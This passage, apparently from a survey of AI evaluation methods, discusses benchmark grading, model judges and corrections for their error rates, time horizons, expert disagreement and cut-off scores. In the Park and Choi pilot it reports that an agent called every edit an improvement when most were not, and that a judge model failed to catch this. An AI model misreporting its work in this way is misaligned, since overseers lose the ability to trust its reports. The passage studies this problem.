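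ShellBench uses all-or-nothing grading, so a system fails a task if it misses one criterion. This suits work that one mistake can ruin, but it is severe. A system that met each of eight criteria 95% of the time, independently, would pass only 66% of tasks. The best of the 12 models, GPT-6 Astra, passed 62.5% of attempts.

One task shows how much a single criterion can affect scores. The user wants a restaurant that every guest can reach, afford and eat at, and asks which files settled the budget and timing. A saved page lists one candidate as open, but an email shows that it has a private event that evening. In 531 attempts, agents chose the right restaurant 522 times but passed only 152 times. In 331 attempts, the agent's only fault was not naming the required files, and it received the same grade as an agent that recommended the closed restaurant. The criterion is legitimate because the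 user asked for the files, but the 29% pass rate greatly understates how often agents chose the right restaurant.

When Koc and colleagues removed the criteria for naming sources and avoiding outdated information, GPT-6 Astra's score rose to 74.7%. Codex moved from fourth to first among the five harnesses, although the top four had been within 0.2 percentage points of each other.

The labels on criteria need care too. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and 79.5% of submissions failed it. An answer that never mentions the pickup also fails. Koc and colleagues think an answer can fail six of the ten most often failed safety criteria in those tasks by omission alone, so the safety score partly measures completeness.

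### Rubrics with graded anchors

Some qualities, such as how practical a travel plan is, don't fit a yes-or-no statement. For these, a rubric can use anchors, which describe the kind of work that deserves a particular score.

*EverydayBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines anchors with stricter checks. In its 77 tasks, an agent must find current information on the web and use it to produce something useful. In one task, the agent recommends one to three studio flats. A program checks the arithmetic of the monthly costs, a model checks that the listing pages support the rents and dates the agent reports, and a rubric covers the quality of the recommendation. A model judge sees the results of the first two checks and scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, with written anchors for 1, 3 and 5. A task passes if the weighted average is at least 85% of the maximum and no part scores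 below 3.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest pass rate, 54.5%. This figure depends heavily on the 85% cut-off for passing. Across the 19 main combinations of model, harness and effort setting, 32% of runs pass at 85%, but 54% would pass at 75% and 7% at 95%. The ranking of systems hardly changes between cut-offs of 75% and 90%. A rubric can therefore show fairly reliably which of two systems is better without establishing whether either is good enough.

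At least three people agreed on each task's criteria, which included needs that a user would reasonably have but not mention. Someone moving from Florida to Minnesota needs advice about cold weather. In another task, a user planning to buy a cabin and rent it to holidaymakers asks for a quick check of the market. GPT-6 Sol listed legal eligibility as a requirement for the property but didn't check whether local rules allow holiday rentals. These criteria test whether a system can identify a problem nobody has described, as the upper tiers require, but they also make the score depend on what a few people thought the user needed.

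Scores for tasks in an open setting can also change after the work is finished. When Huang, Wang and colleagues marked the same finished work again 30 days later, its average score had fallen from 69% to 61% because prices and other details on the cited pages had changed. These scores therefore need a date for the marking as well as for the work.

### Model judges and hidden measures

EverydayBench uses GPT-5.4 as its judge. On a sample of 72 parts of the work, the judge's scores had an average weighted kappa of 0.63 with those of two people, whose scores had a kappa of 0.64 with each other. Agreement was therefore only moderate, but it was about as high between the judge and the people as between the two people.

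The judge also scored more consistently when it had detailed instructions and evidence. When it marked the same work five times with only a general request for a score, its scores typically varied by 4.5 percentage points. Giving it the task's rubric reduced this to 2.6 points, and adding the results of the other checks reduced it to 1.4.

ShellBench's judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, agreed with people on 89.9% of 278 decisions about single criteria. People upheld 186 of its 198 passes but only 64 of its 80 fails, so its fails were wrong more often than its passes in this sample. Under all-or-nothing grading, one wrong fail is enough to fail a good piece of work. The judge's verdicts also varied from one marking to the next: when it graded the same 40 pieces of work several times, six of them passed on some occasions and failed on others. Koc and colleagues didn't have people grade whole submissions,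 so the error rate of the final grades is unknown.

A judge can only use the information it is given. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) tested how much this matters in a small pilot study. An agent repeatedly edited a website to get more visitors to sign up. A simulator, which the agent could not access, calculated the sign-ups from features such as page length and the number of steps. The study compared three ways of deciding whether to keep each edit: trusting the agent's own report, asking a stronger model, or using the simulated sign-ups. The stronger model saw the complete files, the changes and its own earlier verdicts, but not the sign-ups. Each method had three runs of six edits.

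The agent reported every edit as an improvement, but 56% did not increase sign-ups. Of the edits the judge accepted, 44% were regressions, and it rejected 38% of the real improvements. In one case, it approved a new banner and a list of benefits as a clean change, and sign-ups fell by 23.

Park and Choi then gave the agent a task with a visible measure of success. The page had to meet five requirements, such as having an email field and 40 to 80 words of text. The same judge now accepted only edits that made progress. The agent's own reports were still useless, because half of the edits the system kept based on them made no progress.

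With so few runs, the percentages are rough. The simulator's rules were also invented, so even an expert on real websites couldn't have known exactly how its visitors would respond. But the contrast is large, and it supports the view that a better judge can't replace measuring the result. The test of success was completely fixed in both tasks, so the judge failed because it couldn't observe the result, not because the problem was ill-defined. A judge could praise the clinic's plan to cut missed appointments, but the clinic would need the next few months of records to find out whether the plan worked.

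### Correcting for a judge's errors

If evaluators know how often a judge is wrong, they can estimate a system's true pass rate from the judge's verdicts. Let p be the share of results that are really correct. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of correct results that it passes, and its specificity c is the share of wrong results that it fails. It therefore passes a share ps of all results rightly and (1 − p)(1 − c) wrongly, and the observed pass rate q is

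q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in p gives

q = p(s + c − 1) + (1 − c)

and therefore

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is when the test for it is imperfect. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends using it for model judges and estimating s and c from a sample that people have also marked.

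The judges that Yang and colleagues tested for GoldiBench passed 84% of correct edits and 55% of half-strength ones, so s is 0.84 and c is 0.45. Suppose a system is right 20% of the time and all its errors are of this kind. Then

q = 0.2 × 0.84 + 0.8 × 0.55 = 0.608

The system appears to pass about 61% of tasks, three times its true rate. The correction recovers the true rate: (0.608 + 0.45 − 1) / (0.84 + 0.45 − 1) = 0.058 / 0.29 = 0.2.

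This judge's scores fall in a narrow range, from 55% for a system that is always wrong to 84% for one that is always right. It overrates systems that are right less than about 77% of the time and underrates those that are right more often. For example, a system that is right 90% of the time would score 81%.

The correction expands this range again by dividing by s + c − 1, which also magnifies errors. With a divisor of 0.29, each percentage point of error in q becomes about 3.4 points in p. Errors in the judge's estimated accuracy also affect the result. If the judge actually passes 58% of wrong results, as Yang and colleagues found for triple-strength edits, the same observed rate of 60.8% implies a true rate of 11%, not 20%.

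Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance for the corrected rate:

variance = [q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + p² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s + c − 1)²

Here n is the number of results that the judge marks, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of wrong and correct results in the sample that people marked. With n = 500 and m₀ = m₁ = 100, the estimate of 20% has a 95% margin of error of about 31 percentage points, so the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to about 51%. With the same sample sizes, a judge with s and c both at 0.9 would give a margin of about 8 points. When s + c equals 1, the judge passes correct and wrong results equally often, so the observed rate does not depend on p and the formula divides by zero.

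The amount of information in a judge's verdicts varies widely:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a judge that decided whether pairs of comments by reviewers of scientific papers were similar. It had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, which gives a divisor of 0.84, so the correction is quite stable.
- Park and Choi's judge passed 63% of improvements and 40% of regressions when the measure was hidden, a divisor of only 0.23.
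- *Catching One in Five* (2026) concerns a judge that looked for failures in customer transactions and found about a fifth of the known kinds. In one batch it reported no failures at all. The formula can't repair a zero like that, so people have to check some of the conversations themselves.

The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every system. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on biology questions answered by two models. For one judge, s + c − 1 was 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's. Using one set of error rates for both models could make the better model look worse, with apparently high confidence. Evaluators who want to rank systems therefore need people to mark some results from each system, at least until they have shown that the judge's error rates are the same for all of them.

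### Blind comparison with professional work

Evaluators can avoid writing a complete standard by asking whether a system's work is as good as a professional's. In GDPval, a benchmark of tasks from 44 occupations, experts compare the work of models and professionals without knowing who produced it and say which they prefer, according to Koc and colleagues.

A preference doesn't show whether either piece of work is acceptable. If experts prefer the system's work half the time, the system may match professionals on every task, or it may be much better on half the tasks and dangerously worse on the others. The result also depends on which professional's work the system is compared with. Reviewers may also guess from the style which work is the system's, in which case the comparison is no longer blind.

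Reviewers can also judge each piece separately. In METR's 2026 study, four maintainers of open-source projects reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without being told the source. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI acceptance rates by that figure. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Even after the adjustment, they would have rejected about half of the AI changes that had passed the automatic tests.

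Without the human changes, readers might have blamed the models for every rejection. The adjustment is still rough, because reviewers' inconsistency may affect human and AI work differently. The agents, which used models from 2024 and 2025, also had no chance to respond to comments as a human developer would. METR therefore doesn't treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do.

### When experts disagree

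An expert panel can judge work for which nobody can write a standard in advance, but its results are hard to interpret when the experts disagree. The experts may have been careless or unsure, they may have understood the task differently, as the OECD's panel did in 2022, or they may want different things.

Adding experts helps if their disagreement is noise. If each expert independently reaches the wrong verdict 20% of the time, a majority of three is wrong about 10% of the time and a majority of five about 6%. In METR's study, the rejections of human-written changes look mostly like such noise, or like disagreement over minor points of style. On average, the maintainers rated the human-written changes 90% of the way to acceptable, so they seem to have disagreed mainly about the remaining 10%.

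Enlarging the panel doesn't resolve a conflict of values. In a small example from Park and Choi, their agent removed the step in which new users confirm their email address, and sign-ups rose by 7. The judge rejected the edit because it would merely add unverified accounts. Measured by sign-ups, the rejection was a mistake, but the owner of a real website might well agree with the judge, in which case the disagreement is about what the website should achieve.

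Evaluators can look for evidence of which kind of disagreement they have. They can ask the same experts to mark the work again after a few weeks, since noisy verdicts will often change and verdicts that reflect values mostly won't. They can let the experts read one another's reasons, which should clear up misunderstandings. They can check whether verdicts differ by role. If the clinic's managers consistently approve of charging deposits and its patients reject them, the split is probably a real difference of interests.

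This also affects the correction for judge error, because s and c are defined only if each result is either correct or wrong. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or that a rule set in advance settles their disagreements. Suppose a model judge passes 60% of a system's plans for the clinic. Measured against the managers' verdicts, the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, so the corrected pass rate is (0.6 − 0.2) / 0.7, or 57%. Measured against the patients' verdicts, its sensitivity is also 0.9 but its specificity is 0.5, so the corrected rate is (0.6 − 0.5) / 0.4, or 25%. Each rate is correct for its own group, but their average of 41% is correct for neither group, so the evaluator should report the two rates separately unless someone has the authority to decide whose approval counts.

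## How current AI systems do at each tier

Nobody has built a task set to match the clinic's four tiers, so any account of performance by tier has to rely on tests built for other purposes. In those tests, AI systems get near-perfect scores on some very hard but fully specified problems, middling scores on work that people would normally pay for or assign to a colleague, and poor scores where success depends on expert judgement. Showing that scores decline is much easier than showing how much of the decline comes from the problems being less well defined.

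### Proofs and calculations

An unproved conjecture belongs in tier 1, as Fermat's Last Theorem did before its proof. In 2026, AI systems settled several conjectures that mathematicians had failed to resolve for decades. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026), OpenAI published a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Its models found the proof on 18 October, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

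These results took more than patiently applying known methods. OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely an efficient program can approximate the best answer to certain problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, thinks the proof introduces a completely new construction, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). Another AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, noted that anyone can verify the counterexample extremely quickly but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find it.

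Simon thought a hard theorem could be ill structured for its solver if proving it required an outside idea. AI systems can evidently find ideas of this kind, so a lack of originality is unlikely to be the whole reason they do worse on vaguer work.

However, a list of solved conjectures doesn't show how often AI systems succeed. A laboratory can try its models on hundreds of open problems and publish only the ones they solve, whereas the clinic's receptionist needs one particular schedule solved.

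*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested models on 50 unpublished, well-defined research calculations in theoretical physics, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. GPT-6 Astra reached the right final answer on 49, at an average cost of under $3 each. Because there were only 50 problems, the model's true success rate on calculations like these could be from about 89% to nearly 100%.

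Physics calculations fit tier 1 closely but not perfectly, because no short program can check them the way one can check a schedule. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several of the model's correct answers wrong, because the human solutions contained errors that the model had found. The problems were fully defined, but marking the answers depended on experts who could make mistakes.

### Assigned work

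The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) consists of projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and reviewers decide whether its result is at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

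These projects are closest to tier 3, because a brief for an animation leaves much to taste. But their setting is closed, since the client doesn't change the brief halfway through, and in that respect they are more like Reitman's fugue than clinical problems. The reviewers can also compare the work with a finished professional version, so their test of success is more definite than the agent's.

Many of the early failures on the Remote Labor Index were corrupt files and truncated videos, which would be unacceptable under any reading of the instructions. The gap between GPT-6 Astra's 98% in physics and its 21% on the index therefore shouldn't be attributed to vaguer instructions.

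OpenAI's own laboratory provides a different kind of evidence, because there the people assigning the work want it done. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI published estimates of how its coding agents perform on research tasks. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the share that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long OpenAI estimated a person would need:

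| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

In October, agents did better on the longer tasks than they had in March on tasks half that length. These figures may understate how well agents handle tasks with incomplete instructions, because an agent that stops to ask a necessary question may count as having needed help.

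Success also depended heavily on the kind of task. EconoTimes reports estimated success rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. Monitoring fits tier 2 fairly well, since a training run can go wrong in ways nobody listed but engineers mostly know what a healthy one looks like. Inference code looks at least as well-defined, since its output has to match the model's and anyone can measure its speed.

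A scale of definedness would therefore predict roughly equal scores, or a slightly higher one for the code, but the code scored far lower. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, presents the contrast as one between watching tests and writing core code, which are different activities and probably differ in difficulty. There may also be a hidden difference in definedness, because code for a large existing system has to meet requirements that only the team knows.

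### Time horizons

To calculate an agent's time horizon, METR averages the times of the people who completed each task, or estimates the time where it has no reliable attempts. It then fits a curve for the agent's chance of success, p, on a task that takes a person time t:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

The number k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter time at which (t/h)^k equals one quarter. Both horizons measure how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish much faster, so neither horizon is how long an agent can work alone.

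A time horizon summarizes performance across a whole task set and is a poor guide to any one task. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks 90 minutes to 3 hours long, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

By early 2026, agents had nearly saturated even METR's enlarged task suite, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's update of 20 November, which adds much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish long tasks that take a person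 about a working week, and the horizon on the long tasks doubles every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase in a year, compared with roughly fourfold in METR's earlier data, where the long-run trend was one doubling every six or seven months.

METR's original suite is mostly tier 1. METR wanted self-contained, well-specified tasks with success criteria that a program could apply, and it describes them as much "cleaner" than most paid work. The longer tasks have an added weakness because most of their human completion times are estimated rather than measured.

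### Judgement

For one of the new judgement tasks, models designed AI evaluations for METR's researchers, and METR's staff scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful, and the summary of Faisal's article goes further, stating that no model cleared the bar. But both articles quote METR as calling the performance of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". METR's phrase for performance a year earlier was "clearly below the bar".

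The two findings are compatible if METR set its bar somewhat below "we would actually run this". Either way, METR's wording describes models that have moved from well below a threshold to roughly level with it, which is more hopeful than the headlines suggest. It also matters how often METR's staff would find a colleague's evaluation useful. That rate is probably below 100%, since the maintainers in METR's software study rejected some human-written work too.

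Designing an evaluation is a tier 3 task. The aim is clear, but the people who will use the evaluation haven't written down most of what would make it useful, and there is no limit to the number of possible designs. It isn't a tier 4 task, because METR has already decided that it needs evaluations and has the authority to accept or reject them.

In another of METR's judgement tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and fell short of human performance. Scoring an argument is a much narrower task than designing an evaluation. The model starts with all the material and only has to give a score, so only the standard for a good argument is left undefined.

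*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) isolates the same part in AI safety research. A model reads two research proposals and picks the better one, and its score is how often its pick matches the experts' choice. Across 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. Guessing would score 50%, so the model closed a little over a third of the gap between guessing and human performance.

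Even the best model's score may overstate its taste. A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, and the best model scored at the edge of that range. Wang (2026) reran the test in November with three newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored below chance, and the other two scored near chance. A score somewhat below 50% could also be luck, so it doesn't show that a model's taste is worse than chance. But the rerun makes it unlikely that a year of rapid progress in mathematics and programming has carried over to this test.

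Humans match the expert labels only 77% of the time, so some of the labels probably reflect individual preference, and a system would have to copy those preferences to get a perfect score. TASTE therefore measures agreement with a particular group of experts. Such agreement is reasonable to want from a research assistant, but it is not the same as knowing which proposal would have worked.

None of these task sets reaches tier 4, because someone always tells the model that there is something to design, score or choose. The nearest thing to evidence about tier 4 is that people at OpenAI still set the research priorities, but this only describes how the work is divided and is not a scored result.

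### Rival explanations of the gap

The most popular explanation for why AI systems do worse at judgement than at proofs is how they are trained. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a reward when its output passes a check. This is easy to do in mathematics and programming, where a program can do the checking, but hard for choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn whether a choice was good. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* is consistent with this explanation. It reports that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

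Epoch AI also found a partial exception in WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark on which progress had not accelerated. This may be because models have to work there without external tools, and laboratories haven't focused their recent training on that set-up. Epoch AI had too little earlier data to be confident about this. If it is right, checkable answers help only when laboratories train on similar tasks. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR argues that any task a program can grade can also be used for training, so it is very hard to build an automatically graded benchmark that doesn't overstate models' abilities.

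The training explanation and definedness predict the same scores on most tasks, because nobody can program a check for a task until somebody has fixed its test of success. They predict different scores on tasks with a definite test that takes a long time to apply, such as forecasting which of two drugs will prevent more relapses in a two-year trial. That question is well-defined, but an AI laboratory could not easily train a model on thousands of new questions like it. If models did as badly on such questions as they do on TASTE, that would favour the training explanation.

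Task length explains much less of the decline. GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of the TheoPhysEval problems, which typically take an expert up to a day. Reading two research proposals presumably takes much less time, yet models barely do better than chance at choosing between them. Length does matter within one kind of work. In OpenAI's October figures, doubling the length lowered the success rate from 46% to 35%. But even within software, length doesn't always predict success. According to METR's note, OpenAI found no correlation between what a freelance programming task paid, which ought to reflect the hours involved, and how often a model succeeded at it.

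Stricter scoring certainly contributes to the drop from 98% to 21%. TheoPhysEval marks only the final answer, and a referee who also wanted a clear derivation might have passed fewer than 49. The Remote Labor Index requires work as good as a professional's. METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of running tests on it. In its software study, human review roughly halved the pass rate. Halving 98% would still leave 49%, so something else must also contribute.

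The kind of work may matter more than any of these. According to METR's note, time horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, partly because models see poorly. The Remote Labor Index contains a lot of visual work, and the GoldiBench agents that missed a fully specified target image also had trouble seeing. Trouble with images therefore likely explains some of the failures that seem to come from vague briefs.

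The choice of what to delegate affects only the internal figures, and it could bias them in either direction. OpenAI's researchers may delegate the tasks they expect agents to finish, which would raise the success rate. As agents improve, researchers may also delegate harder and vaguer tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement. METR had a similar problem when measuring how much AI speeds up programmers. Some developers kept certain tasks out of the study because they expected AI to speed them up, so the raw data probably understated the effect. The Remote Labor Index avoids this bias because its designers chose the projects and gave every model the same ones.

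### Naam's reading of the internal data

The writer and investor Ramez Naam believes that the internal data undermine time horizons as a guide to real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons at 80% success. According to Faisal, Naam's figures for the tasks that staff assign are about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and about 9 minutes at Google. Estimates for the same models on METR's scale are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict.

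His explanation is close to the idea behind the tiers. Evaluators need tasks that a machine can mark right or wrong, so they choose clear-cut ones and leave out the messiness of real work.

METR agrees with much of this. Its note says that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do 8 hours of a professional's normal work, because most jobs involve other people, unstated context and results that no program can score. METR puts little weight on any single horizon but stands by the long-run growth rate, which Naam thinks is misleading too.

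The factor of 33 depends on several choices, of which the 80% success threshold is probably the most important. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and an 80% horizon of 8 hours. If 15% of the tasks people assign are certain to fail for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing data, a contradictory request or someone changing their mind, the agent's success rate becomes 0.85 × p(t). To reach 80% overall, it needs p(t) to be about 94%, at which point (t/h)^k is one sixteenth instead of one quarter. The 80% horizon falls from 8 hours to 1.6, while the 50% horizon falls only from 40 hours to about 26. If 20% of the tasks were certain to fail, the 80% horizon would be zero, however capable the agent. Impossible tasks are a serious objection, and Naam lists them among the objections he answers.

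The two estimates in Naam's comparison may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people new to the task, like the contractors who took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to make repairs to METR's own code. If OpenAI's estimates of human effort refer to its own researchers, a task that takes them 16 minutes might take newcomers between 80 minutes and nearly 5 hours. The other estimate in the comparison is about 9 hours, so the gap would shrink from 33-fold to between about 2-fold and 7-fold.

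That estimate is indirect. It takes a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which merges many benchmarks into one number, and converts that score into a time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that errors in METR's figures for how long tasks take humans could add a further factor of about 2 in either direction.

The gap looks smaller from the start at 50% success. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, which suggests a 50% horizon of two or three hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon on METR's tasks is about a working week, or 13 to 20 times as long, but differences in how task time is measured could alone account for most of that ratio.

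Naam is right that a horizon from METR's chart shouldn't be read as the length of job one can hand to an agent, and METR would agree. His figures are much weaker evidence that messiness is the cause. His claim about slower growth is harder to dismiss, because a fixed difference in how time is measured wouldn't change the growth rate. But it covers only about four months, and growth would be expected to look slower if researchers were delegating vaguer tasks by the end of that period.

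### Which comparisons isolate definedness

To measure the effect of definedness, an evaluator has to vary how much of the problem is fixed and hold everything else constant. The table lists what else changes in the most common comparisons.

| Comparison | What changes besides definedness |
|---|---|
| TheoPhysEval and TASTE | Subject, form of the answer, reliability of the marking, probably length |
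| OpenAI's monitoring and inference-code tasks | Type of activity, difficulty, perhaps length; it is unclear which is better defined |
| OpenAI's shorter and longer tasks | Length, by design |
| METR-based horizons and OpenAI's internal ones | Scoring, whose working time counts, who chose the tasks |
| METR's long tasks and its judgement tasks | Scoring, type of activity, and the small number of judgement tasks |
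| Complete and goal-missing versions of an AM-Bench task | Very little, but the grading uses a goal the agent never saw |

Only AM-Bench comes close to isolating how well-defined a problem is, and part of the drop in its scores comes from the way it was graded. Kwa and colleagues' analysis of messiness accounts for task length, but its factors mix definedness with other things. METR's judgement tasks have the advantage that the same organisation ran them alongside its long tasks, but Matt Putz of METR expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

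A company with records like OpenAI's could run a cleaner test on its own work. It could sample the inference-code tasks at which agents usually fail, ask the engineers who assigned them to write down every unstated requirement, and rerun the same agents with the fuller instructions and the same reviewers. Missing specifications would be the main obstacle if the success rate rose from 25% to something like the 79% for monitoring. If it stayed near 25%, the main obstacle would be the difficulty of writing the code.

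## Turning test results into a level

Even a task set that isolated definedness perfectly would only produce a pass rate for each tier. Graders would still have to decide what pass rate earns a tier, how to allow for luck, and what to do about a system that passes a higher tier but fails a lower one. Examiners have long made such decisions about people, and much of their experience applies to AI systems.

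### Choosing a cut-off

A cut-off is the score a system must reach to earn a tier. To set it, someone must first decide how good is good enough. NCME's *Module 18 Standard setting I Traditional Methods 1* (2025), a teaching text on educational measurement, quotes a distinction between the performance standard, which is the minimally adequate level of performance, and the passing score, which is a point on the test's scale. For the clinic's week of cancellations, the standard might be "good enough that the receptionist only has to check the schedule once a day". Someone then has to work out what score a scheduler of that quality would get.

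The Angoff method is one of the most common ways to do this. William Angoff described it in 1971 and credited it to Ledyard Tucker. Zieky and Perie, in *A Primer on Setting Cut Scores on Tests of Educational Achievement*, give roughly these steps:

1. Choose 10 to 15 judges who know the subject and the kind of people taking the test.
2. Agree on a description of the borderline candidate, who only just deserves to pass.
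3. Practise on a few questions.
4. Have each judge estimate, for every question, how many of 100 borderline candidates would get it right.
5. Ask the judges with the highest and lowest estimates to explain them, and let everyone revise.
6. Add up each judge's estimates to get that judge's cut-off, then average the cut-offs.

Suppose three judges, fewer than anyone should use in practice, rate five tier 2 tasks from the clinic:

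| Task | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill one cancelled slot | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Cover a nurse's sick day | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Move the interpreter's day | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| Fit in an emergency on a full day | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Cope with a room closing without notice | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Total | 3.70 | 3.30 | 3.90 |

The judges' totals average 3.63 out of 5, so the cut-off is about 73%, although their individual cut-offs range from 66% to 78%. Under University of Edinburgh guidance (2024), judges discuss any question on which their estimates differ by more than 0.2. If judge B had first given the room closure 0.3, the judges might have learned from the discussion that he assumed nobody would tell the scheduler about it, which would mean they had been rating different tasks.

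*Setting Cut-Scores* (Ricker, 2006) reports that panels rating the same questions in different years gave similar estimates. But Zieky and Perie argue that there is no "true" cut-off for a panel to find. Different judges will set different cut-offs, and raising one to keep out unqualified candidates also fails more qualified ones. A high cut-off makes sense for pilots because passing a bad pilot does far more harm than failing a good one. The same reasoning would justify different cut-offs for an AI system that drafts schedules and one that changes them unsupervised.

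The hardest step to transfer to AI is imagining the borderline candidate. Teachers have met hundreds of barely adequate students, and a student who can fit an emergency into a full day can nearly always refill a single slot. AI systems are less consistent. METR notes that they occasionally fail tasks that should be very easy for them, so judges may misjudge what a barely adequate system can do. For the vaguest problems, judges would also have to predict how often a borderline system gives an acceptable answer, even though they disagree about what is acceptable.

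Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by testing real people. In the borderline-group method, qualified judges identify candidates whose skills they consider barely adequate, and the median score of that group becomes the cut-off. The clinic's managers could name barely adequate receptionists more easily than they could imagine a barely adequate machine.

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases a threshold for medical AI on human performance in a simpler way. Doctors wrote answers to 285 cases, and other doctors marked each answer against 30 criteria. The answers met 10.19 criteria on average, so the paper sets the threshold at 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the doctors' own answers fell short. The cases were also unusually hard, because the benchmark excluded those on which three earlier AI models had scored above 50%. The paper states that the threshold is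 not a standard of clinical safety. It reflects what one group of doctors wrote, which may be more or less than a patient needs.

Borrowing an existing pass mark takes even less work, but the mark keeps its meaning only if the test stays the same. *CyberCertBench* (2026) compares models with the roughly 80% that professional certifications such as Cisco's usually require. *Mind the Gap* (Lv, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the practical part of a Chinese office-skills exam and used the exam's pass mark of 60 out of 100 as a reference point. That mark applies to the whole exam, and the practical part is worth only 60 of the 100 points at Level 1. A person with full marks on everything else could pass Level 1 with 20 of the 60 practical points, so requiring 60% on the practical part alone is much stricter.

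### How much of a pass rate could be luck

A test contains a sample of the tasks that belong in a tier, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. Suppose the cut-off is 80% and three systems each pass 90% of their tasks: 18 of 20, 45 of 50 and 180 of 200. A simple rule would award the tier to all three. A more careful rule would require the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to exceed 80%. (A method for computing 95% intervals should produce one that contains the true pass rate about 95% of the time.)

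For small pass-or-fail tests, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. If p is the observed pass rate, n the number of tasks and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 of 20, the lower end is (0.9 + 0.096 − 0.163) / 1.192, or 70%, and the upper end is (0.9 + 0.096 + 0.163) / 1.192, or 97%. The last column of the table shows how often a system that really passes 90% of such tasks would earn the tier.

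| Tasks passed | 95% Wilson interval | Earns the tier? | Passes needed | Chance for a true 90% system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% | No | 20 | 12% |
| 45 of 50 | 79–96% | No | 46 | 43% |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% | Yes | 172 | 97% |

The rule rarely gives the tier to systems that don't deserve it. With any of these test sizes, a system whose true rate is exactly 80% would earn it only 1–2% of the time. But a short test can also exclude good systems, because they need a perfect score with 20 tasks, and with fewer than 16 even a perfect score isn't enough.

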